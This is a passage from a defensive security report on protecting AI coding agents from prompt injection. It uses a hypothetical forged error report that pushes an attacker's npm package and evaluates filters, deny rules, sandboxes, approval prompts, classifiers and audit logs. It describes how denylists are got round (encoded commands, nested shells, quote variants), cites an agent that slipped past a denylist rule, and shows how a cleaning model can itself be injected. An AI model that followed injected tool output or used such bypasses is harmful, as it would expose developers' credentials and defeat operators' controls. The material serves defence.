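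The same paper also tested its own output filter more severely, using AgentDojo's Slack tasks and trying stronger attacks whenever weaker ones failed. The standard attack never succeeded. Payloads disguised as harmless metadata succeeded 12.5% of the time, and a language model that knew about the defence and refined its attacks over ten rounds added another 17.5 points, bringing the total to 30%. The total for PromptArmor, a rival filter that also uses a language model, was 75.5%. The output filter is clearly better, but an operator who had read only the main results would have expected no successful attacks.

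### Faults in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then examined why such a simple filter did so well, and concluded that the benchmarks were too easy and partly broken.

Some attacks in AgentDojo overwrite information that the task needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the payload. The scoring can also be too strict. In one task, an agent that has to send someone a summary gets credit only if that person's inbox contains exactly one new message. Fixing such faults raised undefended GPT-4o's task completion rate under attack from 61% to 72%.

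Agent Security Bench has a worse fault. It adds the attacker's tools to the set the agent has chosen for its task, then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose freely from all the tools, the attack success rate dropped from 73.6% to 9.3%. An agent could also get full marks for usefulness by calling every available tool. InjecAgent doesn't measure usefulness at all, so a filter that deleted every tool result would get a perfect score.

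Das and colleagues used all three benchmarks, so their results on Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent deserve little weight. Their AgentDojo results are more reliable, but the standard attack there has a fixed format with conspicuous tags, so a low attack success rate may mainly mean that a filter recognises the format.

### Cleaning only when the text drives an action

A filter that rewrites every tool result slows the agent down and sometimes deletes text the agent needs. Kim and colleagues' CausalArmor waits until the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message, writing a file or running a command. It then estimates whether the action comes from the user's request or from something else the agent has read, and cleans only the text that seems to have prompted the action.

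The estimate compares how likely the action is with and without each piece of text:

```
influence of X = [ log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X) ] / |Y|
```

Here Y is the proposed action, C is the full context, and X is either the user's request or one tool result. Dividing by |Y|, the number of tokens in the action, prevents long commands from scoring higher just because they are long. CausalArmor flags a tool result if its influence is greater than that of the user's request minus a margin τ. The default τ is zero, and a larger τ flags more results.

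With invented numbers, the calculation for the shop's agent could look like this:

| | Attacker's command (20 tokens) | Running the tests (10 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| log P, full context | −20 | −10 |
| log P, without the developer's request | −22 | −40 |
| log P, without the tracker's result | −60 | −16 |
| Influence of the request | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Influence of the tracker's result | 2.0 | 0.6 |

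The attacker's command depends almost entirely on the tracker's result, so CausalArmor flags that result. It lets the tests run without any cleaning.

Commercial AI services typically don't provide the probabilities this requires, so a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, estimates them. When CausalArmor flags a result, it has another language model clean it, using the user's request and the proposed tool as context. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the payload, because the agent may already have noted that it must follow the payload's advice. Without this step, the average attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. Finally, the agent proposes a new action.

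Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo with Gemini 3 Pro and three attacks, which succeeded 5% to 9% of the time without a defence. CausalArmor cut this to about 0.1% or less. When there was no attack, the agent took 22% longer and completed 87% of its tasks instead of 93%. With PromptArmor, which checks every tool result, the agent took 78% longer and completed 77% of its tasks.

CausalArmor also reports results on DoomArena, a harder benchmark in which another model reads the conversation and rewrites a retailer's product data to fit the conversation. The defence cut the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%, with only a small drop in completed tasks. However, the attacking model did not adapt to CausalArmor itself.

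Kim and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the risk over a whole task:

```
P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)
```

T is the number of steps and M the number of malicious actions available. β measures how strongly the agent prefers the authorised action without the cleaned text, and γ measures how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With ten steps and five malicious actions, the bound is about 0.2% when β + γ = 10. When β + γ = 3, it is about 2.5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The proof assumes that β and γ are both positive, and assuming this for γ amounts to assuming that the cleaning worked.

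Ordinary debugging could also trigger the test. The request "Look into the unresolved errors" gives little support to any particular code change, but a genuine error message may give a lot, so CausalArmor would flag the message. If the cleaning model preserves the error description, this only causes a delay, but the model now has to identify which parts of the text are legitimate. In an example from AgentDojo, a user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice, which announces a rent increase and contains a planted payment request. The cleaning model removed the payment request and kept the rent increase, but the influence score alone couldn't have separated them.

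Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might spread a payload over several tool results so that none stands out. They consider this difficult because the AgentDojo attacks they examined all depended on one decisive passage. Repeating the payload might be easier, because if two results contain the same advice, removing either one leaves the other, so both could score low.

CausalArmor's published algorithm also runs the agent's second proposal without repeating the check. If the cleaning model missed the payload in SHOP-4127 and the agent proposed the attacker's command again, the host would run it.

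### Injecting the cleaning model

A model that reads a payload to remove it can also follow the payload's instructions. Das and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-4, using the same prompt they had used to label their training data. They gave it an email with two planted instructions, one for the agent and one telling the labelling model to skip certain passages. GPT-4 returned the email without marking the instruction to the agent.

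This is why CommandSans uses a small model that hasn't learned to follow instructions and can only output a label for each token. An attacker can cause wrong labels, as the disguised spellings did, but can't make the model write anything. The firewall filters and CausalArmor rely on general language models that produce new text. A payload that took over one of these models could make it leave the forged advice in place or rewrite it more convincingly. The hijacked model would have no tools, so it could do harm only through the text it passes on. Kim and colleagues treat the cleaning model as a replaceable part and don't claim that theirs, Gemini 2.5 Flash, would withstand every attack.

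The host can reduce the risk by asking the cleaning model only for the positions of the passages to delete, then deleting them with ordinary software. Every word that reaches the agent will then have come from the original record. An attacker might still get the model to overlook the payload or drop the "not" from a genuine warning, but could not get it to add a sentence. Deleting passages could be less robust than rewriting the whole result, though, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues credit part of their output filter's robustness to such rewriting.

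The host should also keep the untrusted integrity label on cleaned text, so that the rule on shell commands still applies if the sanitiser missed a sentence.

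## Deny rules on tool calls

A deny rule blocks tool calls that match a stated pattern or condition, and software enforces it outside the model. It takes effect after the model proposes a call and before the call runs, so it can still stop the attacker's command if the forged advice has got past every label and filter. The host evaluates its rules as a function with three inputs:

```
decision(tool name, arguments, session state) = allow, ask or deny
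```

Allow runs the call, deny refuses it, and ask holds it until a person decides. Session state is what the host has recorded about the session, such as the integrity label on the context window. The FIDES policies depend mostly on that label, while the deny rules built into today's coding agents depend mostly on the call itself.

### Precedence and defaults

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code rules take the form `Tool(specifier)`. For example, `Bash(npm test *)` matches shell commands that begin with `npm test`, and `Read(~/.aws/**)` matches every file under `~/.aws`.

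When several rules match a call, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first match decides, even if a later rule is more specific, so an operator who denies `Bash(aws *)` and allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)` has blocked both. Docker's agent software instead checks allow rules before ask rules. If an operator allows all `npm` commands but wants a prompt before `npm install`, Claude Code shows the prompt, while Docker's order lets the installation run without one.

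In Claude Code, adding an allow rule can't weaken a deny rule, but a type of extension called a mod can approve calls that a deny rule refuses. Mods can't do this if the machine has managed settings or the user has signed in with a Team or Enterprise account. A company's administrators control managed settings, and developers can't override them, so the shop should put its deny rules there.

The operator also has to choose whether the system blocks a call that no rule matches (default-deny) or runs it (default-allow). Claude Code normally prompts the user before running an unmatched shell command, unless it recognises the command as read-only. In `dontAsk` mode it blocks the command instead of prompting, and in `bypassPermissions` mode it runs the command.

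One broad allow rule can turn default-deny into default-allow. *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer's blog post, quotes a configuration its author used to recommend that combined `dontAsk` with the allow rule `Bash(*)`. This let every shell command run except the few on a deny list.

### Four levels of enforcement

The agent's own permission settings are the easiest level to set up, and they apply to every tool. Hooks are more flexible because the operator writes them, and they can also strip tool output. Claude Code can run a hook before each tool call to refuse the call, force a permission prompt or skip it. According to Anthropic, a hook that returns "allow" doesn't override deny and ask rules, so a carelessly written hook can't bypass them.

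A hook can also use information that the rule lists don't have. The shop's hook could refuse any package missing from the project's lockfile, which lists the exact packages the project uses. It could also require approval for every shell command once the agent has read the error tracker.

The other two levels restrict running processes. An operating-system sandbox limits the files a process can open, and egress control limits the network addresses it can reach. Both are necessary because, according to University of Vermont guidance, an agent has two routes to a file. The built-in file tools run inside Claude Code, while shell commands start separate processes, so a control on one may not cover the other.

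### Rules for the shop's agent

The shop could start with these settings for Claude Code:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny":  ["Read(~/.aws/**)", "Read(~/.config/gh/**)",
              "Bash(npx *)", "Bash(curl *)", "Bash(wget *)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(npm install *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
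    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/"], "allowRead": ["."] },
    "network": { "allowedDomains": ["packages.shop.example"] }
  }
}
```

The two `Read` rules cover the folders that hold the cloud key and the GitHub token. The `npx` command downloads a package and runs it immediately. The one permitted network address is the shop's own server, which holds copies of packages its engineers have approved.

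| Step of the attack | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads SHOP-4127 | None | The call runs, because the task requires it |
| The agent proposes the attacker's command | `Bash(npx *)` or `Bash(npm install *)` | Claude Code refuses the first form and asks about the second, but another form may get through |
| The command tries to download the package | `allowedDomains` | The download fails, because the shop's server has no copy |
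| The package looks for the key and the token | `denyRead` | The process can't open the files |
| The package contacts the attacker's server | `allowedDomains` | The connection fails unless the developer approves the new address |

The third row depends on the shop having its own package server. Many teams would instead allow the public npm registry, where the attacker published the package, so it would download normally. The registry also accepts uploads, so an attacker could use it to send out stolen data.

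The outcome in the last row depends on the developer's answer, because Claude Code by default asks about a new address instead of refusing it. Administrators can turn that prompt off with the setting `allowManagedDomainsOnly`.

These file rules don't protect keys in environment variables. *Secure agent setup*, from the documentation of the open-source project Apache Magpie, describes a script that removes variables that look like credentials before it starts the agent.

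### Why command text is a weak basis for a rule

The rule `Bash(npx *)` is useful against a careless attacker, but many commands can have the same effect. Because a shell is a programming language, an attacker can start the same program by its full path, from inside a script or through another program, and the command's text will differ each time. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no procedure can always determine what a program will do from its text.

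The opposite problem is that one permitted command can do many things. *Stop asking me* gives the example of `gcloud`, Google's command-line program, which can read logs but also change a company's infrastructure. The weak point in the shop's rules is `npm test`, which runs whatever the project's files define as the tests. The permission rules let the agent both edit those files and run the tests, so a payload could achieve the attacker's goal by getting the agent to do both.

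### Cursor's command denylist

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, used to offer a mode that ran the agent's commands automatically unless they were on the user's denylist. Listed commands needed the user's approval, so the denylist entries were ask rules in this report's terms.

Backslash Security's *The Denylist Delusion* (July 2025) described four ways an agent could get around a denylist of commands. The agent could encode a command, run it inside a second shell, write it to a script and run the script, or vary its quotation marks. Adding entries can't fix the last of these, because the shell ignores the extra marks and there is always another variant the user hasn't listed. Backslash concluded that for each command on the list, infinitely many unlisted ones do the same thing.

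According to Backslash, Cursor first replied that users should have added the shells to the denylist as well, then said it was "officially deprecating the denylist feature in release 1.3." Backslash sells a competing safeguard, but anyone who knows how a shell handles quotation marks can check the argument.

The list could also fail without an attacker. In *Agent Bypasses Denylist*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user complains that the agent ran `npm` despite a rule against it, by setting a variable at the start of the command. Agents often try another way when they are blocked, and this one was probably only trying to start a server.

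Better parsing removes some of these gaps. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code splits chained commands, checks each part against the deny rules, and ignores variables set at the start of a command. Apache Magpie's documentation says that Claude Code checks only the first command in a chain, which was perhaps true of an older version. An operator can quickly check which behaviour the installed version has by testing it with a harmless command. Anthropic still warns that a rule of this kind "isn't a security boundary around the program."

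Backslash recommended an allowlist instead. That is the better choice, although Cursor's allowlist had failures of its own:

- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), an entry in a public register of vulnerabilities, describes how an attacker could nest a forbidden command inside a permitted one. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.
- HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) reports another parsing flaw, in versions from 1.3.4 until 2.0, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.
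- *The Agent Security Paradox* describes the misuse of commands built into the shell, which Cursor trusted. Its author reported the problem in August 2025, and Cursor released a fix in January 2026.

The first two were parsing mistakes that Cursor could correct. A denylist of command texts fails even when the software parses every command correctly, because the list can never be complete.

The shop could avoid command text altogether. The deny rule `Bash`, without a specifier, removes the shell from the list of tools the model receives. The shop could then provide an MCP tool that runs the tests and takes no arguments. The agent could still put harmful code in a test, so the tests would need a sandbox of their own.

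### Limits on files and network

A sandbox is harder to get around because the operating system checks each file a process tries to open, whatever command started the process. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Both also apply their limits to every process that a command starts, including the attacker's package. According to Apache Magpie, a forbidden file on Linux doesn't appear to exist.

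Claude Code sends network traffic from the sandbox through a proxy, a separate program that connects only to approved hosts. Anthropic advises using file and network limits together. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send out any file it can read. It could also alter system files to regain network access if its file access were not limited.

Apache Magpie accordingly calls its own command patterns "advisory" and treats the network allowlist as the real control. But sandboxes also have gaps, some of which come from default settings:

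- By default, sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer. The shop's `denyRead` rule closes this gap, though the shop may have to reopen folders that its tools need.
- If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code gives a warning and runs commands without it, unless the operator sets `failIfUnavailable`.
- When the sandbox causes a command to fail, the agent may ask to run it outside. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents this.
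- Some programs, such as Docker, don't work inside the sandbox. If the operator exempts one, no limits apply to it.

Even perfect settings would leave other gaps. The proxy approves connections by host name and doesn't decrypt them, so it can't distinguish a harmless upload from one containing a stolen key. If the shop allowed `github.com`, the package could post the shop's source code to an attacker's repository there. Code inside the sandbox may also be able to disguise a connection to a forbidden host as one to an approved host. A proxy that decrypts traffic would help with both problems, but somebody has to run it and protect its keys.

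MCP servers run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can post comments through one has another way to send data out. The sandbox also lets the agent write to the project folder, so a harmful change there could take effect later outside the sandbox.

### ClawGuard

The shop's rules are the same whatever the developer asks for. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead creates new rules for each task. Before any tool runs, the model reads the user's request and drafts lists of the network domains, files and commands that the task should and shouldn't involve. The user can edit the lists before they take effect. Because the model hasn't yet read any tool output, a forged error report can't influence the lists.

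A second set of rules, the base rules, stays the same for every task. It covers dangers such as access to stored credentials, and the task's rules can't override it. At each call, ClawGuard checks the command, the file path and the network destination against both sets. It denies anything on a forbidden list, allows anything on a permitted list, and asks the user about the rest. The strictest result decides the call. If the user doesn't answer within a time limit, ClawGuard blocks the call.

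Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise three blog posts and save the result. One post contains an instruction to send the user's private SSH key to an outside server. ClawGuard blocks the command because the task doesn't need the command line and because the base rules forbid access to the folder with the key. The agent then saves its summary. The first reason would not apply in the shop's case, because debugging needs the command line.

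They tested ClawGuard with five models in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The largest gains were against instructions planted in tool descriptions and in skills, which are packaged instructions that users download to extend an agent. The table gives the percentage of attacks stopped, averaged over the five models.

| Benchmark | Where the attacker plants the payload | No defence | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
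| SkillInject | Skill files | 56.7 | 86.7 |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 62.1 | 89.5 |
| MCP Security Bench | Tool descriptions and MCP responses | 75.9 | 94.2 |

A defence could add little against payloads in ordinary tool output, because the undefended models already stopped at least 92.8% of these attacks, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped all of them. Tenet's forged Sentry errors usually succeeded against popular coding agents of the same year, so the published benchmark attacks are probably much easier to resist than a payload written to fit a developer's task.

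How much ClawGuard reduces agents' task performance depends on how many approvals the user gives. With none, agents kept 87.4% of their original performance on average, and 94.9% on coding tasks. With up to three approvals per task, they kept 95.1% on average. But in the security tests, Zhao and colleagues had the software refuse every request for approval. The security results therefore correspond to the 87.4% average, and may not hold when users grant approvals, because a user may also approve an attack.

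Some attacks succeeded without any forbidden call. In one, a skill contained an instruction to give websites about sustainable energy a high score without reviewing them. The agent could do that without any unusual file or command, so ClawGuard had nothing to block.

### Separating a suggestion from permission

A tool's output may legitimately suggest what to do next, as an error message does when it points to a broken file. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), published in August, argues that such a suggestion should never count as permission. Its system, SARA, lets the agent read everything, but keeps three records outside the agent:

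1. K, the permissions in the user's request: which operations the user wants, and on what.
2. F, the actions that tool outputs have suggested, with their arguments.
3. H, the calls that SARA allowed and that ran successfully, with their results.

A separate model fills in F. It reads each tool output without seeing the user's request and records any action requested in the text. For example, it records an email address that appears in a request to forward a report, but not one in a contact list, which is ordinary data. An entry in F makes SARA examine later calls more closely, especially those with outside effects, but doesn't mean that the text is malicious.

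SARA allows a call under full review only if it passes three tests:

```
allow = goal support AND chain support AND argument support
```

The first test is whether the operation is in K. The second is whether any earlier results the call relies on came from successful calls in H. The third is whether every argument has a proper source, such as the user's request or a legitimate lookup.

Another rule prevents a suggestion from gaining authority through repetition. Suppose the shop's agent copies the attacker's package name into its notes and later reads them. The name is now also in H, but SARA still treats it as the tracker's suggestion because it appeared in F first. Only the developer's request could authorise it.

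*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* compares SARA with other defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds while working. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, in percent.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: attack success rate | AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
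| None | 72.5 | 15.8 | 65.0 | 16.1 |
| ClawGuard | 68.8 | 4.5 | 52.2 | 4.3 |
| CaMeL | 40.9 | 0.11 | 25.3 | 0.12 |
| SARA | 66.7 | 0.06 | 56.0 | 0.17 |

SARA stopped about as many attacks as CaMeL and let the agent complete far more tasks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the attack success rate fell from about 33% to 0.62% on AgentDojo and from 31% to 0.63% on AgentDyn.

The researchers also removed parts of SARA one at a time. The attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo rose to 3.4% without the tracking of suggested actions and to 2.5% without the argument test. Removing H didn't make attacks more successful, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell by 10 to 13 percentage points, because it could no longer justify using the file names and identifiers it had looked up.

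The extra checks raised input tokens to 1.91 times the undefended agent's on AgentDojo and 2.21 times on AgentDyn. ClawGuard raised them to about 1.4 times in the same tests, although Zhao and colleagues had measured a 5% increase on harmless tasks.

All the attacks used four fixed templates, none of them tailored to SARA, and the two main models are old. SARA's tests rely on a language model's judgement rather than a fixed rule on file paths, so an attacker who knew the system could try to make a package look like a normal part of the repair. The design also excludes users who tell the agent to follow whatever outside content says. A developer who asks the shop's agent to "apply the suggested fix" comes close to doing this.

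### What people do with approval prompts

An "ask" rule depends on the user's judgement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic article. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts.

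Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the software replaced one ordinary approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, a decline called approval fatigue.

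Anthropic published the study to justify replacing prompts with its own product. The testers also had none of their own code or credentials at stake, so developers at work may be more careful. But the attacker's command in SHOP-4127 would look like a sensible repair, and the testers mostly missed even obviously dangerous commands. If the shop's developer did no better than the testers, an ask rule would let the attacker's command through about six times in seven.

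Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the protection off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips all prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

### A classifier in place of the person

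Claude Code's auto mode sends most tool calls that would otherwise require the user's permission to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool outputs or the agent's explanations, so forged advice in a tool output never reaches it. Auto mode also ignores very broad allow rules, because they would let commands skip the classifier.

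By default, the classifier treats running code from outside repositories as a reason to block, unless the code comes from a package already listed in the project's files. The shop's attacker relies on an unlisted package, so this policy suits the case well.

In the experiment with the testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In earlier tests, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true rate for that last group could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. That mistake is easy to make when a request is as vague as "Look into the unresolved errors".

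Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. However, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average when the same models ran without the classifier, so the test provides much more evidence about the models than about auto mode.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user. This limit is also useful with fixed deny rules, because an agent that is repeatedly refused may eventually find a form of the call that the rules don't cover. The host should record each refusal in the audit log.

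The shop could reserve human approval for a few decisions that a person can judge, such as adding a new package to its own server. The host could write the approval request itself, as it could with integrity labels, stating that the package isn't in the lockfile and giving the date its author first published it.

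## Audit logs of agent actions

An audit log is a lasting record of an agent's tool calls, their results and the policy decisions about them, kept for detection and investigation. The log doesn't block anything. If the forged error report gets past every label, filter and deny rule, the log can help the shop notice the theft, work out how it happened and revoke the right credentials. This only works if the log is read by a person or by software that looks for suspicious sequences of calls.

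### Debugging output and the agent's own account

Programmers use debugging output to find faults in their own software, so they record whatever they expect to need. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) describes MCP's version of this, in which a server can send the client messages at eight levels of severity, from "debug" to "emergency", but only when the client asks for them in a request. The tracker's server might report that it returned twelve errors, but it couldn't report the attacker's command, because the command ran through a different tool.

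The July 2026 revision deprecated this feature, which will keep working for at least twelve months. According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation for Python developers, nothing in the protocol replaces it. An operator who wants an audit log therefore has to produce it in the host, a gateway or the tools.

The agent's account of its work is even less suitable, because it comes from the model that the attacker has influenced. In the covert attacks Lee and colleagues studied, the agent's final reply didn't reveal the attack. The host should log the calls it runs rather than rely on the model's account of them.

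OpenAI points out that an operating system's logs mostly show what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, so defenders have to work out why its coding agent Codex did it. Codex can therefore export users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, use of MCP servers, and the network connections its proxy allowed or refused.

### What to record

A useful record of one tool call has nine fields:

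| Field | What the host writes | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the call ran | To put events from several systems in order |
| Session | An identifier for one run of the agent | To find the other calls in the same run |
| Identity | The developer's account and the agent's name | To tell the agent's commands from the developer's own |
| Tool | The function and the server that offers it | To find every use of a risky tool |
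| Arguments | The exact values in the call | To see which command ran |
| Result hash | A short fingerprint of the returned data | To check what the agent read |
| Data source | Where the data came from and who could write to it | To find text from strangers |
| Policy decision | Allow, ask or deny, and the rule responsible | To find the rule that let the call through |
| Approver | Whoever answered the prompt, if anyone did | To tell a person's mistake from a missing rule |

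The fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two different inputs that share a hash. An investigator can therefore confirm that a copy of an error report is the one the agent read, even if the log doesn't hold the text. But any change to the data changes the hash. If the tracker received SHOP-4127 again, its count would rise from 3 to 4 and the hash of the whole record would no longer match. The shop should hash the message separately or keep a copy of the text.

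Claude Code's exported events contain many of these fields. According to Anthropic, they show whether Claude Code accepted or rejected a call, and whether its configuration, a hook or the user determined that decision. They also distinguish a user's one-time approval from a permanent one. The events include each result's size in bytes, which is much weaker evidence than a hash because many texts have the same length. Claude Code cuts any argument string over 512 characters, so the log may lack the end of a long command. Last9's *Claude Code* adds that all events following a user prompt share an identifier, which makes them easy to collect.

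### Tracing the command back to the forged report

Suppose the shop has the ask rule on `npm install` but hasn't turned on the sandbox, and the developer approves the attacker's command. The log then contains these four records, all from session 7c41 and all under the identity "developer 12, through the coding agent":

| | Time (UTC) | Tool and arguments | Result hash | Data source | Decision | Approver |
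|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:05 | Tracker: list unresolved errors | 6b1f… | Tracker, open to anyone with the public key | Allow | None |
| 2 | 09:14:09 | Tracker: read SHOP-4127 | e92a… | Tracker, open to anyone with the public key | Allow | None |
| 3 | 09:14:31 | Shell: `npm install` [attacker's package] | 40d7… | Command output | Ask | Developer 12 |
| 4 | 09:15:20 | Shell: `npm test` | c385… | Command output | Allow | None |

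At 11:40 the cloud provider warns the shop that somebody is using its key from an unfamiliar address. An investigator could work backwards as follows:

1. The key was on developer 12's laptop, so the investigator searches that developer's sessions for commands that ran new code. Record 3 installed a package that isn't in the project's lockfile.
2. The investigator pulls up the rest of session 7c41. The developer's request doesn't mention the package, and records 1 and 2 show that the agent had just read text from strangers.
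3. The investigator fetches SHOP-4127 from the tracker and compares its hash with the one in record 2. They match, so the text is the same as when the agent read it.
4. The message recommends the package by name.
5. The investigator searches the whole log for other sessions that read SHOP-4127 or installed the package.

The log records the order of events and not the model's reasons, so it can't prove that the advice caused the command. But the agent is very unlikely to have come up with the attacker's package name by itself.

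The tool-call log doesn't show which files the package opened, so the shop has to revoke both the cloud key and the GitHub token unless an operating system log shows that the package never reached one of them. The package couldn't have stolen the cloud key before 09:14:31, the time in record 3, so the investigator can concentrate on how the key was used in the shop's cloud account after that.

### The NSA's guidance

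The US National Security Agency found that much MCP software couldn't support an investigation like this. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), the agency reports that the protocol's specification has only basic guidance on logging and that many implementations keep no log or record only minimal operational details, though it gives no figures. It also criticises the protocol for not defining how to connect a session with an identity, so a log might show that session 7c41 ran a command but not whose agent ran it.

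NSA asks operators to log every call to a tool or a model, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The log should also include source information from web request headers. It should let investigators follow a sequence of actions across sessions and help detect malformed requests and failed authorisations. NSA recommends sending the logs to the monitoring systems that an organisation's security team already uses.

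These recommendations cover most of the nine fields but would leave a gap in the shop's case. Headers identify the client that called the tracker's MCP server, which was the shop's own agent, but not the stranger who wrote the error report. The host would therefore have to add a record of who could write to each data source.

The NSA worked from the November 2025 version of the protocol. The July 2026 revision removed sessions, so the host now has to assign its own identifier to group calls in the log instead of using the protocol's session identifier.

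### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for logs and measurements, so that operators can combine records from different vendors' software. Its conventions for AI represent an agent's work as a trace, a tree of timed operations called spans. Adapted from the examples in Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a trace of the shop's agent could look like this:

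```
invoke_agent bug-fixer
├── chat                        the model decides to read the error
├── tools/call get_issue        the MCP client sends the call
│   └── tools/call get_issue    the tracker's server handles it
├── chat                        the model proposes a command
└── execute_tool shell          the host runs the command
```

All six spans share one trace identifier. Agents and MCP servers used to produce separate traces that were hard to match. A client can now send the identifier with each request, and the July revision of MCP standardised the names of the fields that carry it, as Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in May.

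Work on OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions began in April 2024, but they are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that, as of 21 August, the repository had no official release and still marked the conventions as "Development". Field names may therefore change, and after an update a saved search for suspicious commands could return no results without giving an error.

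The default settings are a bigger problem for an audit log. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which predates the move, requires only one field on every tool span, the type of operation. It recommends including the tool's name but leaves out the arguments and result unless the operator opts in, because they may contain sensitive information. With these defaults, the trace would show that the shop's agent ran a shell command at 09:14:31 but not which command. The tool span also has no standard fields for the policy decision, the approver or who could write the data.

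Claude Code has a similar default. Dash0 lists separate settings for logging the text of prompts, the details of tool calls and the content that tools receive and return. The shop would need at least the setting for tool call details to see the attacker's command.

Tracing systems also often keep only a sample of traces to save money. That is fine for measuring response times, but if the shop kept one trace in ten, it would have no record of a one-off attack nine times out of ten. The shop should exempt its audit records from sampling.

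### A chain of hashes

An attacker who can edit the log could turn record 3 into another harmless test run. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by giving each record a hash that also depends on the previous one:

```
h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)
```

H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. For the shop's four records, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
h(1) = H(h(0), record 1) = 3fa9…
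h(2) = H(h(1), record 2) = b07c…
h(3) = H(h(2), record 3) = 91e4…
h(4) = H(h(3), record 4) = 5d20…
```

If the attacker changes record 3 and leaves the hashes alone, anyone who recomputes h(3) will get something other than 91e4…. If the attacker also replaces h(3), h(4) will be wrong, because h(3) was one of its inputs. The same check detects records that were removed from the middle or reordered.

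However, H is public, so an attacker who can rewrite the entire file can recompute every later hash, and the altered log will pass the check. Deleting records from the end is even easier. If the attacker deletes records 3 and 4, the first two records and their hashes are exactly what the log contained at 09:14:10, so nothing in them can show that more records followed.

Storing the latest hash on another computer solves both problems. If that computer holds h(4), a log that stops at h(2) must be missing records. A rewritten log will end in a different hash, since it is infeasible to find other records that produce the same h(4).

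The hash protects the log only after it leaves the laptop. If the host sent the latest hash at the start of every minute, h(3) would leave at 09:15:00, and the attacker's package would have 29 seconds to remove record 3. Before running a shell command, the host should log the arguments and the decision and send the new hash. It can log the result in a separate entry afterwards.

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the records since the host wrote them, but not that they were true. The chain also can't restore a deleted record. If the shop has to choose, it should send complete copies of the records to another machine before it adds a chain. A chain is most useful when someone outside the team, such as an auditor, needs to check that the people who keep the log haven't altered it.

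### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The agent must not be able to change or delete the log, because an attacker who takes over the agent can use all of its permissions. A log file in the developer's home folder is therefore a poor choice, because the agent could edit it from the command line and the attacker's package could delete it after stealing the key.

The host should send each record to a separate machine, using an account that can add records but can't read, change or delete them. Permission to add records can still cause trouble, as it did with Sentry's public key. If the attacker's package stole the shop's logging credential, it could hide record 3 among thousands of invented calls. The receiving machine should therefore add its own timestamp and the sender's identity to each record, so that investigators could treat everything that arrived from the laptop after 09:14:31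 with suspicion.

If an action is logged only after it finishes, an interruption can prevent the record from being written. Last9's description of Claude Code lists one event for the answer to a permission prompt and another for the end of a tool call, and only the second includes the shell command. If that list is complete, a package that shut down Claude Code during installation would leave evidence that the developer had approved a shell command, but not which one. A hook that runs before each tool call could record the whole command before it runs.

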